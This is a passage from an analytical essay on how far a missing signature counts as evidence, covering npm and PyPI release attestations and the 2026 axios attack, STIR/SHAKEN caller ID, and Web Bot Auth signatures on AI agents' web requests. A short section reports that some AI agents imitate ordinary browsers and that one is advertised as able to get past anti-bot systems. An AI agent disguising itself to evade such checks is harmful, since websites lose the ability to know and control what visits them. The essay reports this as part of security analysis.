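The first row comes from Solarin and colleagues and the second from PyPI (2025). The npm figures come from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which sampled only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. The same study found attestations on 40% to 53% of popular PyPI packages, depending on the sample. *PyPI now supports digital attestations* reported that only 20 of PyPI's top 360 packages had them in November 2024. The registry-wide shares are presumably low because many packages' maintainers have published little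 since attestations became available.

Even among popular npm packages, then, a missing attestation at most doubles the odds that a release is malicious.

### Fifty signed releases in a row

On a registry where 10% of packages are signed, an unsigned release has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1.

Suppose the programmer uses a package whose maintainer signed all of the last 50 releases, and the 51st arrives unsigned. The relevant signing share is this maintainer's own. Fifty signed releases don't prove that the maintainer will always sign, so 100% would be too high an estimate. Laplace's rule of succession is more cautious. If an event has occurred in k of n trials, the rule estimates the chance that it will occur in the next one as (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no unsigned releases in 50, the chance that an honest release is unsigned is 1/52. If a thief with a stolen password cannot sign,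 the likelihood ratio is 52.

Even then, the release may be unlikely to be malicious. If one release in 10,000 is malicious, a likelihood ratio of 52 raises the probability to about 0.5%. Refusing the release is still sensible if installing malware would do more than about 190 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a safe one. For many programmers it would, because refusing often just means using last month's version, while malware may steal every password on the computer.

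Laplace's rule assumes that a maintainer's signing rate is fixed and that every rate is equally likely beforehand, but maintainers' rates vary widely. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that once a package had one signed file, its later files were signed 42.6% of the time on PyPI, 88.3% on Docker Hub and 96.0% on Maven Central. Those shares give ratios of about 1.7, 8.5 and 25. The shares include packages whose maintainers signed once and then lost interest, so a run of 50 signatures should count for more.

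Automation makes the record more reliable. On crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, Santos-Grueiro found 26 packages that had adopted trusted publishing. Of their next 519 releases, only three used an ordinary token, which would give a ratio of about 170. But 18 of the 26 had set the registry to refuse tokens, so the group was unusually committed.

### The axios attack

On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript package that sends web requests and is downloaded more than 100 million times a week. Google and Microsoft later attributed the attack to North Korea.

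*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes at length a post-mortem in which the axios maintainer Jason Saayman described how the attack happened. Somebody posing as a company founder invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the attacker control of the computer and access to his npm account.

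Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compared npm's records for the malicious version 1.14.1 and the genuine version before it, 1.14.0. The record for 1.14.0 listed GitHub Actions as the trusted publisher. The record for 1.14.1 lacked that evidence and listed only Saayman's account, with an email address that the attacker had changed. The axios code was the same in both versions, but the attacker had added a dependency on a new package, plain-crypto-js, which installed the malware.

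The second malicious version, 0.30.4, belonged to an older line of axios that some programs still used. Saayman had never moved that line to trusted publishing, and the genuine 0.30.3 had no attestation either. Anyone who compared 0.30.4 only with earlier releases in that line would therefore have seen no downgrade.

Trusted publishing had not kept the attacker out of the newer release line. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) had announced that npm would accept releases only from the workflow a maintainer had authorised. But the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, noted that people with direct access to a package could still publish with a token, and that anyone who took over an account could turn off trusted publishing.

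StepSecurity, a security company, was among the first to notice the attack. *Behind the Scenes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the company's automated analysis rejected axios 1.14.1 as soon as npm published it. The missing attestation was one of six warning signs, which also included a dependency that no axios code used and a missing change log entry. Separately, StepSecurity's monitoring software detected computers that had installed axios contacting an unfamiliar server. An engineer confirmed the attack within minutes of the alert.

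| Time on 31 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:21 | Attacker publishes axios 1.14.1 |
| About 01:00 | Attacker publishes 0.30.4; outsiders first detect the attack |
| 01:38 | Another axios maintainer begins work on a public warning and contacts npm |
| 03:15 | npm removes both versions |

These times come from Saayman's post-mortem; Datadog Security Labs put the removal at about 03:40. The attacker also controlled Saayman's GitHub account and used it to delete public warnings. Sharma counted about 20 deletions.

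The downgrade was therefore visible in public records from the first minute. It helped an automated system reach a verdict, but StepSecurity had so much other evidence that it would probably have caught the attack anyway. The missing attestation could have helped ordinary users more, because they had no analyst and their software could have refused 1.14.1 on that ground alone.

### Package managers that refuse downgrades

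A package manager is a program that downloads and installs packages. In November 2025 one of them, pnpm, introduced an optional setting called "no-downgrade". It ranks versions with a trusted publisher highest, then those with an attestation, then those with neither. If a version ranks below any version of the same package published earlier, pnpm 10 stops the installation. aube's *Trust policy downgrades* describes the same rule in another package manager and calls a refusal to install "a signal to investigate".

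pnpm compares a release with the best evidence in the package's history, not just with the release before it. An attacker who publishes eight malicious versions in a row, as happened to the package nx in 2025, would otherwise trigger only one refusal. The drawback is that one lapse can affect honest releases for months. In July 2024, the maintainers of undici-types published a version without an attestation, and pnpm's rule blocks every later version that lacks one too.

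Santos-Grueiro tested the pnpm setting on the latest versions of 1,000 popular npm packages and 997 recently updated ones. It blocked 1.6% of the popular packages and 7.6% of the others. One old release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. The semver project had released a security fix in version 7.5.2 with an attestation. A month later, a maintainer applied the same fix to the older version 6 by hand, without an attestation. pnpm blocks that release as a "possible package takeover", along with any package that needs it.

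The uuid project had a similar problem in April 2026. It fixed a vulnerability on three older release lines, publishing the first fix manually and the other two through its trusted publisher. pnpm blocked only the manually published fix. Five days later the project published that fix again through the trusted publisher, and pnpm allowed it.

A downgrade can have other innocent causes. According to aube, a maintainer may use a shortcut that skips the attestation step. The OpenJS Foundation found that an error as small as a wrong capital letter could silently break attestations. npm doesn't offer attestations for private source code, so a project that makes its repository private loses them. A project could also lose its trusted-publisher record by moving to a build service that npm doesn't support. npm began to support CircleCI only in 2026, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now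 supports CircleCI* (2026).

npm has since removed one more cause. A package could previously have only one trusted publisher, so some maintainers kept a token for test versions or older lines. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) lifted that limit in September.

Users deal with false alarms by making exceptions. Kochan's *pnpm 10.22* introduced a list where users can exempt packages, with particular versions of chokidar and webpack as examples. Of the 4,516 public projects that Santos-Grueiro found using the no-downgrade rule, 37% had exempted something, and 994 had exempted semver 6.3.1. Exempting one version is fairly safe, but 290 projects had exempted whole packages. A project that exempted all of axios after a false alarm over 0.30.3 would also have let in the malicious 0.30.4.

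One user asked pnpm to compare releases only within the same major version, which would have allowed semver 6.3.1. A pnpm maintainer replied that a thief with a stolen token can publish on any release line. Santos-Grueiro's calculations support both points. Keeping separate histories for each major version would unblock at most 59 of the 92 blocked installations, but would also admit 3 of the 17 malicious releases that the rule catches, including axios 0.30.4. A hurried security fix and an attack on an old release line can look identical in npm's records of publisher and attestation.

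### How many attacks the rule catches

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks with stolen credentials, which involved 41 malicious releases. pnpm's rule would have flagged 17 of those releases, all in the five attacks on packages that had earlier evidence. The packages in the other seven attacks had no earlier evidence, so the rule could not have detected a drop.

A larger count covered 1,654 npm packages that attackers compromised since April 2023. Only 17.5% had earlier evidence. Two large campaigns accounted for about half of those, so the share could easily be quite different in future. The rule would have flagged at most 12% of the malicious versions.

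These results allow a rough check on the worked example. Among 18,225 stable npm releases in Santos-Grueiro's samples, the rule blocked 83, or 0.46%. If those releases were honest, a refusal is about 26 times as likely for a malicious version as for an honest one. One package accounts for 66 of the 83, and without it the ratio would be about 130. The 52 from Laplace's rule lies between these two ratios. But the malicious and honest releases came from different sets of packages, and the 12% figure for malicious versions relies on assuming that the ones npm removed had no attestations unless there was evidence that they did.

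With the access they had, the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule. pnpm checks only whether a release has an attestation, not whether it comes from the project's usual repository, so an attacker could build the malicious version in his own repository and attest it there. If attackers learn to do this, h will rise and the ratio will fall sharply.

A stricter check would also compare the signer's name. But the name in the certificate usually includes the branch or tag, which may change with every release, so a check on the full name raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases. Leaving out the branch and tag cut that to 13.9%. Alternatively, a maintainer can make a package a declared signer by setting npm to refuse tokens. That would have stopped the 20 malicious releases in the 12 attacks in which the thief had only a token, but none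 of the 21 in which the thief controlled the account and could change the setting.

### Malicious releases with valid attestations

Some attackers take over the build system, so the malicious release carries the project's genuine attestation. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers, and pnpm's rule flags none of them.

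getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat* describes two cases from 2026. In May, an attacker got into the build process of TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages, stole a login token from the build machine's memory and published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. All had valid attestations. In June, an attacker with a stolen GitHub account used Red Hat's existing build process to republish 32 packages with malware that stole passwords.

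The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package, used two methods. The first two malicious versions came through the project's own workflow. Two later ones, uploaded with a stolen token that nobody had revoked, lacked attestations. The attestations did not prevent the attack, but Martin-Jones wrote in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that they helped responders work out what the attacker had done.

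The blog Adventures in Nodeland complained that programmers overestimate the protection attestations give, and argued for waiting before installing anything new. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes such a delay, which is one day by default and doesn't depend on signatures. The malicious releases in the 12 attacks Santos-Grueiro studied stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41. The no-downgrade rule would have caught the other five. But a delay also holds back urgent security fixes, and it works only if somebody else installs or inspects the new version first.

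## Caller ID: signed calls and robocalls

Congress decided when US phone calls had to carry proof of who was calling, while companies such as Google and Microsoft made that decision for email, websites and software. The law has required most phone companies to sign their customers' calls since 2021, but only a little over half of calls arrive signed. An unsigned call is barely more likely than any other to be a robocall, an automated call that usually plays a recorded message.

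### How a phone company signs a call

Callers can spoof their number, making a call appear to come from a different number, such as somebody else's. Spoofing is sometimes legal, as when a business shows its main number on every outgoing call. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for internet-based phone networks, lets phone companies vouch for the number shown.

Suppose the café owner phones the wholesaler. The café's phone company writes a short record that contains the calling number, its own name and a letter from A to C, and signs the record with its secret key. The record and the location of the matching public key travel with the call. If the record gets through every network on the way, the wholesaler's phone company fetches the key and checks the signature. The company can then use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

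The letter shows how much the signing company knows, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone companies:

| Level | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, knows the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
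| C | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad, or it cannot meet the conditions for A or B |

The industry calls this letter an "attestation", which here means the phone company's level of confidence in the caller's number. Even an A doesn't mean the caller is honest. The café never holds a key, so the letter's reliability depends on how carefully the café's phone company checks.

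The STIR/SHAKEN Governance Authority, an industry body, sets the conditions phone companies must meet to get certificates and can revoke a company's permission to sign.

### From the TRACED Act to older networks

The TRACED Act of 2019 directed the FCC to make phone companies adopt STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC (2020) required them to do so on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, but asked only for "reasonable measures" towards a solution on older networks, which cannot carry the signed record.

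| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2021 | General deadline for internet-based networks |
| 2022 | The FCC extends the duty to companies that bring foreign calls into the country |
| 30 June 2022 | Deadline for small companies without network facilities of their own |
| 2023 | The FCC extends the duty to the first company that receives an unsigned call from the caller's phone company |
| 30 June 2023 | Deadline for other companies with 100,000 lines or fewer |
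| 18 September 2025 | Compliance date for rules on outside signing services: the phone company must choose the level itself and use its own certificate |

In April 2025, the FCC (2025) proposed that companies still using the older networks either upgrade or adopt a signing method that works without internet technology. In March 2026, it made it easier for companies to retire old equipment. The 2025 proposal was still pending in May 2026, when the FCC proposed further rules on unsigned calls.

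### What an unsigned call shows

TransNexus, which sells call-signing and robocall-prevention software, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. The FCC relies on these figures. The figures cover calls that these companies receive from other phone companies, so they aren't a sample of all US calls.

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reported that 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share in more than five years of records, and that 3.2% of all calls were robocalls. The last two columns below follow from its figures:

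| Signature on arrival | Share of all calls | Robocalls among these calls | Share of all robocalls | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 17% | 0.5 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 7% | 1.2 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 20% | 2.6 |
| None | 52.5% | 3.5% | 57% | 1.1 |

About 43% of robocalls arrived signed, compared with 48% of other calls, so a missing signature has a likelihood ratio of 0.57/0.52, or about 1.1. The published shares for A, B and C add up to only 47.5%, and the table counts the other 7.3% of calls as unsigned. If those calls were signed, the ratio would be 1.2 if they included robocalls at the same rate as A-level calls, or 0.9 at the C-level rate.

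Learning that a call is unsigned raises the chance that it is a robocall from 3.2% to about 3.5%. A person who ignored every unsigned call would miss about 28 calls that aren't robocalls for each robocall avoided, and would still get 43% of the robocalls. Some robocalls are also welcome, such as a school's message that it is closed for snow.

The level on a signed call is more useful. Compared with an unsigned call, an A-level call has half the odds of being a robocall, and a C-level call is about twice as likely to be one. The differences used to be larger. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2023* (2023), B-level calls were 4.4 times as likely to be robocalls as unsigned calls.

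Even when an A is correct, the person answering learns very little about who is calling. The FCC (2025) acknowledged that authentication often does not let people "know who is calling", and proposed that phone companies show a verified name whenever they show that a call has an A.

### Signatures lost on the way

The café's call may pass through several phone companies before it reaches the wholesaler's. If one of them uses an older network, the signed record is lost, and the wholesaler's phone company can't tell whether the café's company signed the call.

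Any honest caller can lose a signature this way, because phone companies often choose the cheapest route for a call regardless of the technology. The trade group INCOMPAS (2026) put the loss at about 61% of signed calls. That is suspiciously close to the 62% of all calls that arrived unsigned in September 2025, which must have included calls that were never signed.

The share of calls that arrived signed fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, before recovering to the 2026 record. TransNexus attributed the fall at least partly to older networks. In its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), it suspected that some companies were deliberately using those networks "to launder their identity" from calls they had signed. ACA International, a trade association, and other groups told the FCC that scammers did this so that their calls were less likely to be blocked.

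The share of calls that are signed also depends on who carries them. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*, which presents data from the call analytics company Transaction Network Services (TNS), reports that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. If no robocaller signed, a missing signature would have a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 as evidence of a robocall between the largest carriers, and about 1.2 between smaller ones. If receivers applied the large carriers' standard to everybody, a customer of a small rural phone company could therefore look far more suspicious than a customer of a large one.

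In May 2026 the FCC proposed to forbid companies from deliberately choosing an older route when they could use one that preserves the signature. It also proposed that phone companies block unsigned calls that use North American numbers and reach them directly over an internet connection, with exceptions for public safety calls and for companies that receive calls from abroad. It called such calls "presumptively unlawful" because the company handing over the call would have been required to sign it, so the missing signature would itself show that somebody had broken the rules. As with Chrome's "not secure" label, this argument holds even if few of the unsigned calls are scams. But this rule would block the café's call, not just label it, because of a mistake by its phone company.

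The FCC asked how many legitimate calls the rule would block, and whether dishonest companies would respond by abandoning internet connections. Calls that had crossed an older network would need a new signature from the next company, which could give them only a C. More calls would then arrive signed, but the café's A would have become the signature level with the highest share of robocalls. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, had already warned the FCC that C-level signatures could lead phone companies to block its users' calls or mark them as spam.

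### Companies that sign for robocallers

Robocallers can get their calls signed without stealing a key if they find a phone company willing to sign them. In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had put A-level signatures on 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had accepted its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers.

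Other evidence suggests this was not an isolated lapse. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. TNS found that in the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, which nobody can be entitled to use, while smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs.

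A phone company may profit from signing calls carelessly. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that phone companies earn money from the volume of calls they carry, whether or not the calls are honest. It also reported that 48% of illegal calls had an A-level attestation. That is higher than the 17% for robocalls in the table above, but the two figures cover different sets of calls.

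Resellers create a more innocent problem. If the café buys its phone service from a reseller, the company that signs the call may know only the reseller. The FCC has proposed that the reseller, which knows the café, choose the level.

Some bad calls correctly receive an A-level attestation. The National Consumer Law Center, in comments filed with two other groups, pointed out that callers can rent phone numbers for temporary use (NCLC, 2026). A scammer who rents a number has the right to display it, just as the spammers of 2004 owned their $5 domains.

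Lost signatures do more than signed robocalls to make an unsigned call uninformative. If 55% of honest calls arrived signed, the likelihood ratio for an unsigned call would be only 2.2, even if no robocalls were signed. If 99% of honest calls arrived signed, the ratio would be 35, even if 65% of robocalls were signed too.

### Tracing calls

Phone companies screen calls by deciding within moments whether to let each one through. Investigators trace a call they already suspect by looking for the company that put it on the network. A missing signature could help only with screening, but a signature can help investigators trace a call even when it is a scam. The 43% of robocalls that arrive signed therefore make a missing signature a weaker warning, but they give investigators a name to start from. Some registries of AI agents are also meant to help with tracing.

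Without a signature, investigators have to ask each phone company along the route which company handed it the call. A valid signature identifies the company that signed the call, and that company can't plausibly deny signing it. ZipDX, a conferencing company that also analyses robocalls, reported that the originating phone company had signed the call in about 65% of traces. It also found that 25 companies accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, and 45 for 90%. More than 11,000 companies are listed in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, so investigators can concentrate on a very small fraction of them.

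Receivers can use the same information to judge signers by their record. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2023* (2023) reports that, for the ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls, 79.4% of A-level calls were robocalls, compared with 8.0% of all calls. The odds of a robocall were therefore about 44 times higher for an A-level call from one of those ten than for calls overall. The true figure for such companies may be lower, because TransNexus picked the ten with the worst results that month, but the signer's name was clearly much better evidence than the attestation level. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) reports that the ten worst signers gave an A to 98.6% of the calls they signed.

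The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) explains that the FCC can remove a company from its database, after which other phone companies must stop accepting calls directly from it. The Governance Authority can revoke a company's permission to sign. Its annual report, STI-GA (2026), attributes the "subtraction and addition of many authorized service providers" in 2025 to FCC enforcement and other orders. No company had appealed a revocation to the FCC by May 2026.

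But tracing stops calls only if someone acts on the result. The National Consumer Law Center cited SK Teleco, a phone company that repeated traces had identified as a source of scam robocalls. The companies that received its calls learned of those traces and kept accepting the calls. The FCC has also acknowledged that companies it removes from the database may get back in.

In TransNexus' data, robocalls fell from 8.0% of calls in September 2023 to 3.2% in August 2026. Among B-level calls, they fell from 32% to 3.8%. Enforcement may have contributed, but the number of phone companies supplying the data also grew over that period, and the figures don't separate the causes.

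The FCC's May 2026 proposals would require phone companies to investigate the companies that send them calls and to cut off likely sources of illegal calls. In September, a coalition of 49 attorneys general was still urging the FCC to strengthen those requirements, according to Eastwood (2026, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Pushing Federal Government*).

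## Web Bot Auth: signing an agent's web requests

Phone companies sign calls from people and machines alike. On the web, people's browsers don't sign requests, and very few AI agents do. An unsigned request to a website could therefore come from a person, an honest agent that doesn't sign, or a harmful agent.

Web Bot Auth is a scheme for signing automated web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the draft that an IETF working group was developing in September 2026. The group had planned to submit a finished standard for approval that April, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for many websites, and Major works for Google.

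### A signed request

Websites now recognise automated visitors mainly by Internet address and by the User-Agent header, a line of text in which software gives its name. Anybody can copy the header. Addresses are harder to fake, but cloud companies rent them out, and an operator that has to change addresses loses the reputation attached to the old ones, as Nottingham (2026) notes in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*. With Web Bot Auth, the wholesaler can recognise the café's agent by its signature, without any earlier arrangement between the two.

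Suppose the agent fetches the wholesaler's page for arabica beans. Its request might look like this, with words in capitals in place of long values:

```
GET /beans/arabica HTTP/1.1
Host: wholesaler.example
Signature-Agent: sig="ADDRESS"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796472000; expires=1796472060;
                 keyid="FINGERPRINT"; tag="web-bot-auth"
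Signature: sig=:SIGNATURE:
```

The first two lines ask for the page, and the other three headers carry the proof:

- **Signature-Agent** gives the HTTPS address where the café publishes its public keys, here cafe.example.
- **Signature-Input** lists what the signature covers: the website's name, the method (GET, which fetches a page), the path of the page and the Signature-Agent header. It also gives the fingerprint of the key and the times, in seconds since 1970, when the signature starts and expires. This one lasts from noon to one minute past noon, UTC, on 5 December 2026.
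- **Signature** contains the signature itself.

The wholesaler's server then looks in a fixed place on cafe.example for the key directory, a short file of public keys. It picks the key with the matching fingerprint and uses it to check the signature. The server keeps a copy of the directory, so it doesn't have to fetch the file for every request.

The wholesaler recognises the café by the address of this directory, so the café can change keys without losing its record. To change keys, it publishes the new key beside the old one and later removes the old one. But the draft provides no way to revoke a key. If someone steals the café's key, the café can only delete it from the directory and wait for each website to refresh its copy of the directory. In the draft's example, websites may keep a copy for a day.

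### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A thief can sign from his own domain and move to another when websites block him, as spammers did with throwaway domains in 2004. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the scheme for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

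If the café owner uses ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's service signs the request, so the wholesaler learns which company's agent sent it but not which customer gave the instruction. A request from a thief using ChatGPT Agent would carry the same kind of signature. The IETF group's charter excludes authenticating end users, and Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would let websites track that person.

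Sometimes an agent sends its request through a browser that another company runs in the cloud. Both the agent and the browser can sign the request, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's. This gives the wholesaler evidence that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act on its behalf.

### Expiry and replay

The draft requires a signature to cover the website's name and the Signature-Agent header, but not the method or the page. If an agent signs only this minimum, anyone who sees the request can reuse its signature on other requests to the same website until the signature expires. HTTPS hides the signature from the networks that carry the request, but not from intermediaries that handle the request for the website.

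Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about one minute, according to the guide *web-bot-auth*. An agent can also limit reuse by signing the method and path, as in the example, or by adding a nonce, a number meant for a single use. A nonce helps only if the website keeps a record of the ones it has seen. The draft leaves that to each website, and according to the guide, Cloudflare doesn't check nonces.

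Even the example's signature wouldn't fully protect an order, because the quantity is usually in the body of the request, which none of these parts covers. If somebody with access to the request changes the agent's order from 20 kilograms to 200, the signature still passes. To prevent this, the agent has to send a hash of the body and sign that too. Meunier and Major made the hash optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, but it matters for the payment schemes built on the same signatures.

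A website may also receive a signature that it can't check, for example because the café's directory is offline. When one operator's directory fails, many websites can be left unable to verify any of that operator's requests. Meunier and Major advise websites to treat an uncheckable signature as one signal among several, which is safer than treating the request as either verified or forged.

### How many agents sign

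*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025. It relied on public information and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents' behavior. It found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven of the 30 published stable User-Agent names and IP address ranges that a website could check. Six imitated ordinary visitors by using Chrome's User-Agent text and home or local IP addresses. The maker of one agent, Browser Use, advertised that the agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

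If one honest agent in 30 signs and no harmful agent does, the likelihood ratio for a missing signature is 1/(29/30), or 1.03. Thirteen of the 30 are business platforms, which often work through direct connections to company software and may rarely visit public websites. If we exclude them, one honest agent in 17 signs and the ratio is 1.06.

Both figures count products, but a website needs to count requests. If ChatGPT Agent sent half of all honest agents' requests, s would be 50% and the ratio could reach 2. But if harmful users chose ChatGPT Agent as often as honest users did, h would equal s, and a missing signature would be no evidence.

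More operators have started to sign their requests. For example, a Cloudflare post reproduced on enggist shows a Signature-Agent header from Shopify's online store. However, no one seems to have published the share of agents' requests that arrive signed. Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* tracks the adoption of standards for AI agents among the top 200,000 domains, but it counts websites rather than agents' requests.

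Websites can still identify many unsigned visitors. Lindahl (2025), who works for the web archive Common Crawl, pointed out on the group's mailing list that many of the larger good bots already publish their addresses. In the index, at most eight of the 30 agents either signed or published checkable identifiers. If no harmful agent did either, a request that a website couldn't identify either way would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.4.

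### Why human visitors change the sum

More than half of Internet traffic is now automated, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, 2026), Cloudflare's review of the market for web content. Estimates vary with what people count. In the July 2025 talk *Web Bot Auth Background and Context*, Nottingham quoted the security company Imperva's figure of 51% for 2024. The IETF (2025) minutes of the same session give 30% for traffic that is neither human nor from a browser. Bots that run real browsers may account for some of the gap.

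Suppose that 430 of every 1,000 requests come from people, 560 from honest agents and 10 from harmful agents, and that no harmful agent signs.

| Honest agents that sign | Unsigned requests from people | Unsigned requests from honest agents | Chance of harm, any unsigned request | Chance of harm, unsigned request from a known agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 430 | 560 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 30 | 430 | 541 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
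| 50% | 430 | 280 | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 430 | 56 | 2.0% | 15% |
| 99% | 430 | 6 | 2.2% | 64% |
| 100% | 430 | 0 | 2.3% | 100% |

When the website can't tell agents from people, the share of honest agents that sign makes little difference. Even if they all signed, the 430 honest requests from people, out of 990 honest requests in total, would still arrive unsigned, so the likelihood ratio would be at most 990/430, or about 2.3. A missing signature becomes strong evidence only when something else shows that the sender is an agent.

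If each request were an order with the same costs as the wholesaler's, confirming every unsigned order by text message would be worthwhile once 88% of honest agents signed. Checking every unsigned order manually would never be worthwhile, and neither would refusing them all, which would turn away at least 43 people for each harmful agent. For orders the wholesaler knows are from agents, the text message is worthwhile once 11% of honest agents sign, the manual check once 82% do, and refusal once 98.2% do.

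*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) mentions some signs that a visitor is automated, such as sending many requests, leaving little time between them or seeming to retrieve the entire site. Tests based on these signs make mistakes. Suppose the wholesaler's software flags 80% of agents and 1% of people as automated. If 99% of honest agents sign, about 48% of the unsigned requests the software flags are harmful, compared with 64% if the software made no mistakes. If harmful agents disguise themselves so well that the software flags only 20% of them, the figure drops to 19%. The IETF group can't work on this problem, because its charter excludes techniques for telling non-participating bots from people.

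The base rate is at least as uncertain. Imperva put malicious bots at 37% of all traffic, far above the 1% in the example, though any such figure depends on what counts as malicious. At that rate, 73% of automated requests would be harmful. If nine in ten honest bots signed, that share would rise to 96% among unsigned requests. A website with that much harmful traffic might reasonably refuse every unidentified bot already, so signatures would mainly help honest bots get in.

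### Does a missing signature tell a website nothing?

In a late revision of the draft, Meunier and Major added section 6.11, on unsigned requests. They write that a verifier that receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender", not even whether it is a person or a machine. Each website may decide how to treat requests it can't attribute, but they add that the draft gives it no grounds to treat unsigned ones differently.

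That is very nearly right at today's adoption rate. If one in 30 honest agents signs, a missing signature raises the chance of harm in the example from 1.00% to 1.02%, and the chance that the sender is human from 43% to 44%. If a tenth of harmful agents also sign, a missing signature slightly lowers the chance of harm instead.

The claim is wrong at high adoption, although an unsigned request wouldn't necessarily be suspicious. If 90% of honest agents signed their requests, people would send 87% of the unsigned ones, and if 99% signed, people would send 96%. A missing signature would then be good evidence that the sender was human. If the website already knew that the sender was an agent, it would be good evidence of harm.

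A missing signature can already be informative about a particular sender. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT Agent signs each of its requests, so an unsigned request in its name is suspicious however few other agents sign. An unsigned order from the café's account with the wholesaler would also be suspicious after 50 signed ones, as would an unsigned 51st release of the software package.

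The draft makes a missing signature hard to use as evidence in such cases. It has no counterpart to DMARC's "reject" policy or to HSTS, so an operator has no standard way to declare that it signs every request. An unsigned request also lacks the address by which the wholesaler recognises the café, so the wholesaler can notice a downgrade only if something else, such as a login, connects the order with the café.

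Advice on specification.website is close to Meunier and Major's position: "Signed requests earn trust; unsigned ones do not lose it." Strictly, both halves can't be true, because if signed requests are safer than average, unsigned ones must be riskier. But when signatures are rare, the risk for unsigned requests barely changes. This is the case if one honest agent in 30 signs, which leaves about 981 of the 1,000 requests unsigned. The risk for unsigned requests doubles if 90% of honest agents sign.

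Meunier and Major may still have good reasons to discourage websites from punishing unsigned requests. Those reasons concern the effects on the web, which have been in dispute since the group's early meetings.

### The objections of November 2025

At the group's meeting in Montréal on 4 November 2025, several participants asked what problem the group was trying to solve, and the chairs skipped the detailed presentations to discuss that. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Eric Rescorla said "the internet is for users" and that he didn't want to kill anonymous browsing. He wanted the group to work on protecting websites from heavy traffic, without necessarily telling one bot from another.

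Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot run by Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products for the public. The organisation might use the bot to check what price a shop shows to an anonymous person. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price. Samuel Schlesinger called the example very compelling and thought that helping a site block Consumer Reports would be a bad outcome.

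Such a price checker is an honest agent that can't sign without defeating its purpose. Agents like it are worse off as more honest agents sign. At today's adoption, many honest agents are unsigned. If 99% of them signed, there would be about six honest unsigned agents for every ten harmful ones, and a shop that detected the price checker could justify refusing it on that ratio alone.

A partial answer in Nottingham's later document is that a bot can probably continue such work if websites can't distinguish it from an ordinary browser. That is true, but honest researchers then have to rely on the same disguises as everybody else.

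Gillmor also argued that websites and hostile bots would keep trying to outwit each other whatever the group did, and that signing would then amount to "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper expected commercial operators to be fine and worried more about independent ones with few resources. She also doubted that a bot's identity was a good guide to its behavior. Nottingham saw advantages in identity but acknowledged that reputations build up over time, which could concentrate the business in fewer bots. John Levine compared the problem to spam and said that email reputation still isn't perfect after three decades of development.

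A key and a directory should cost a small operator very little. Getting thousands of websites to trust an unfamiliar address is harder, and a large company they already know has a clear advantage. This part of the fast-lane objection seems right to me only if websites treat signed requests from unknown operators worse than those from well-known ones, which the draft allows.

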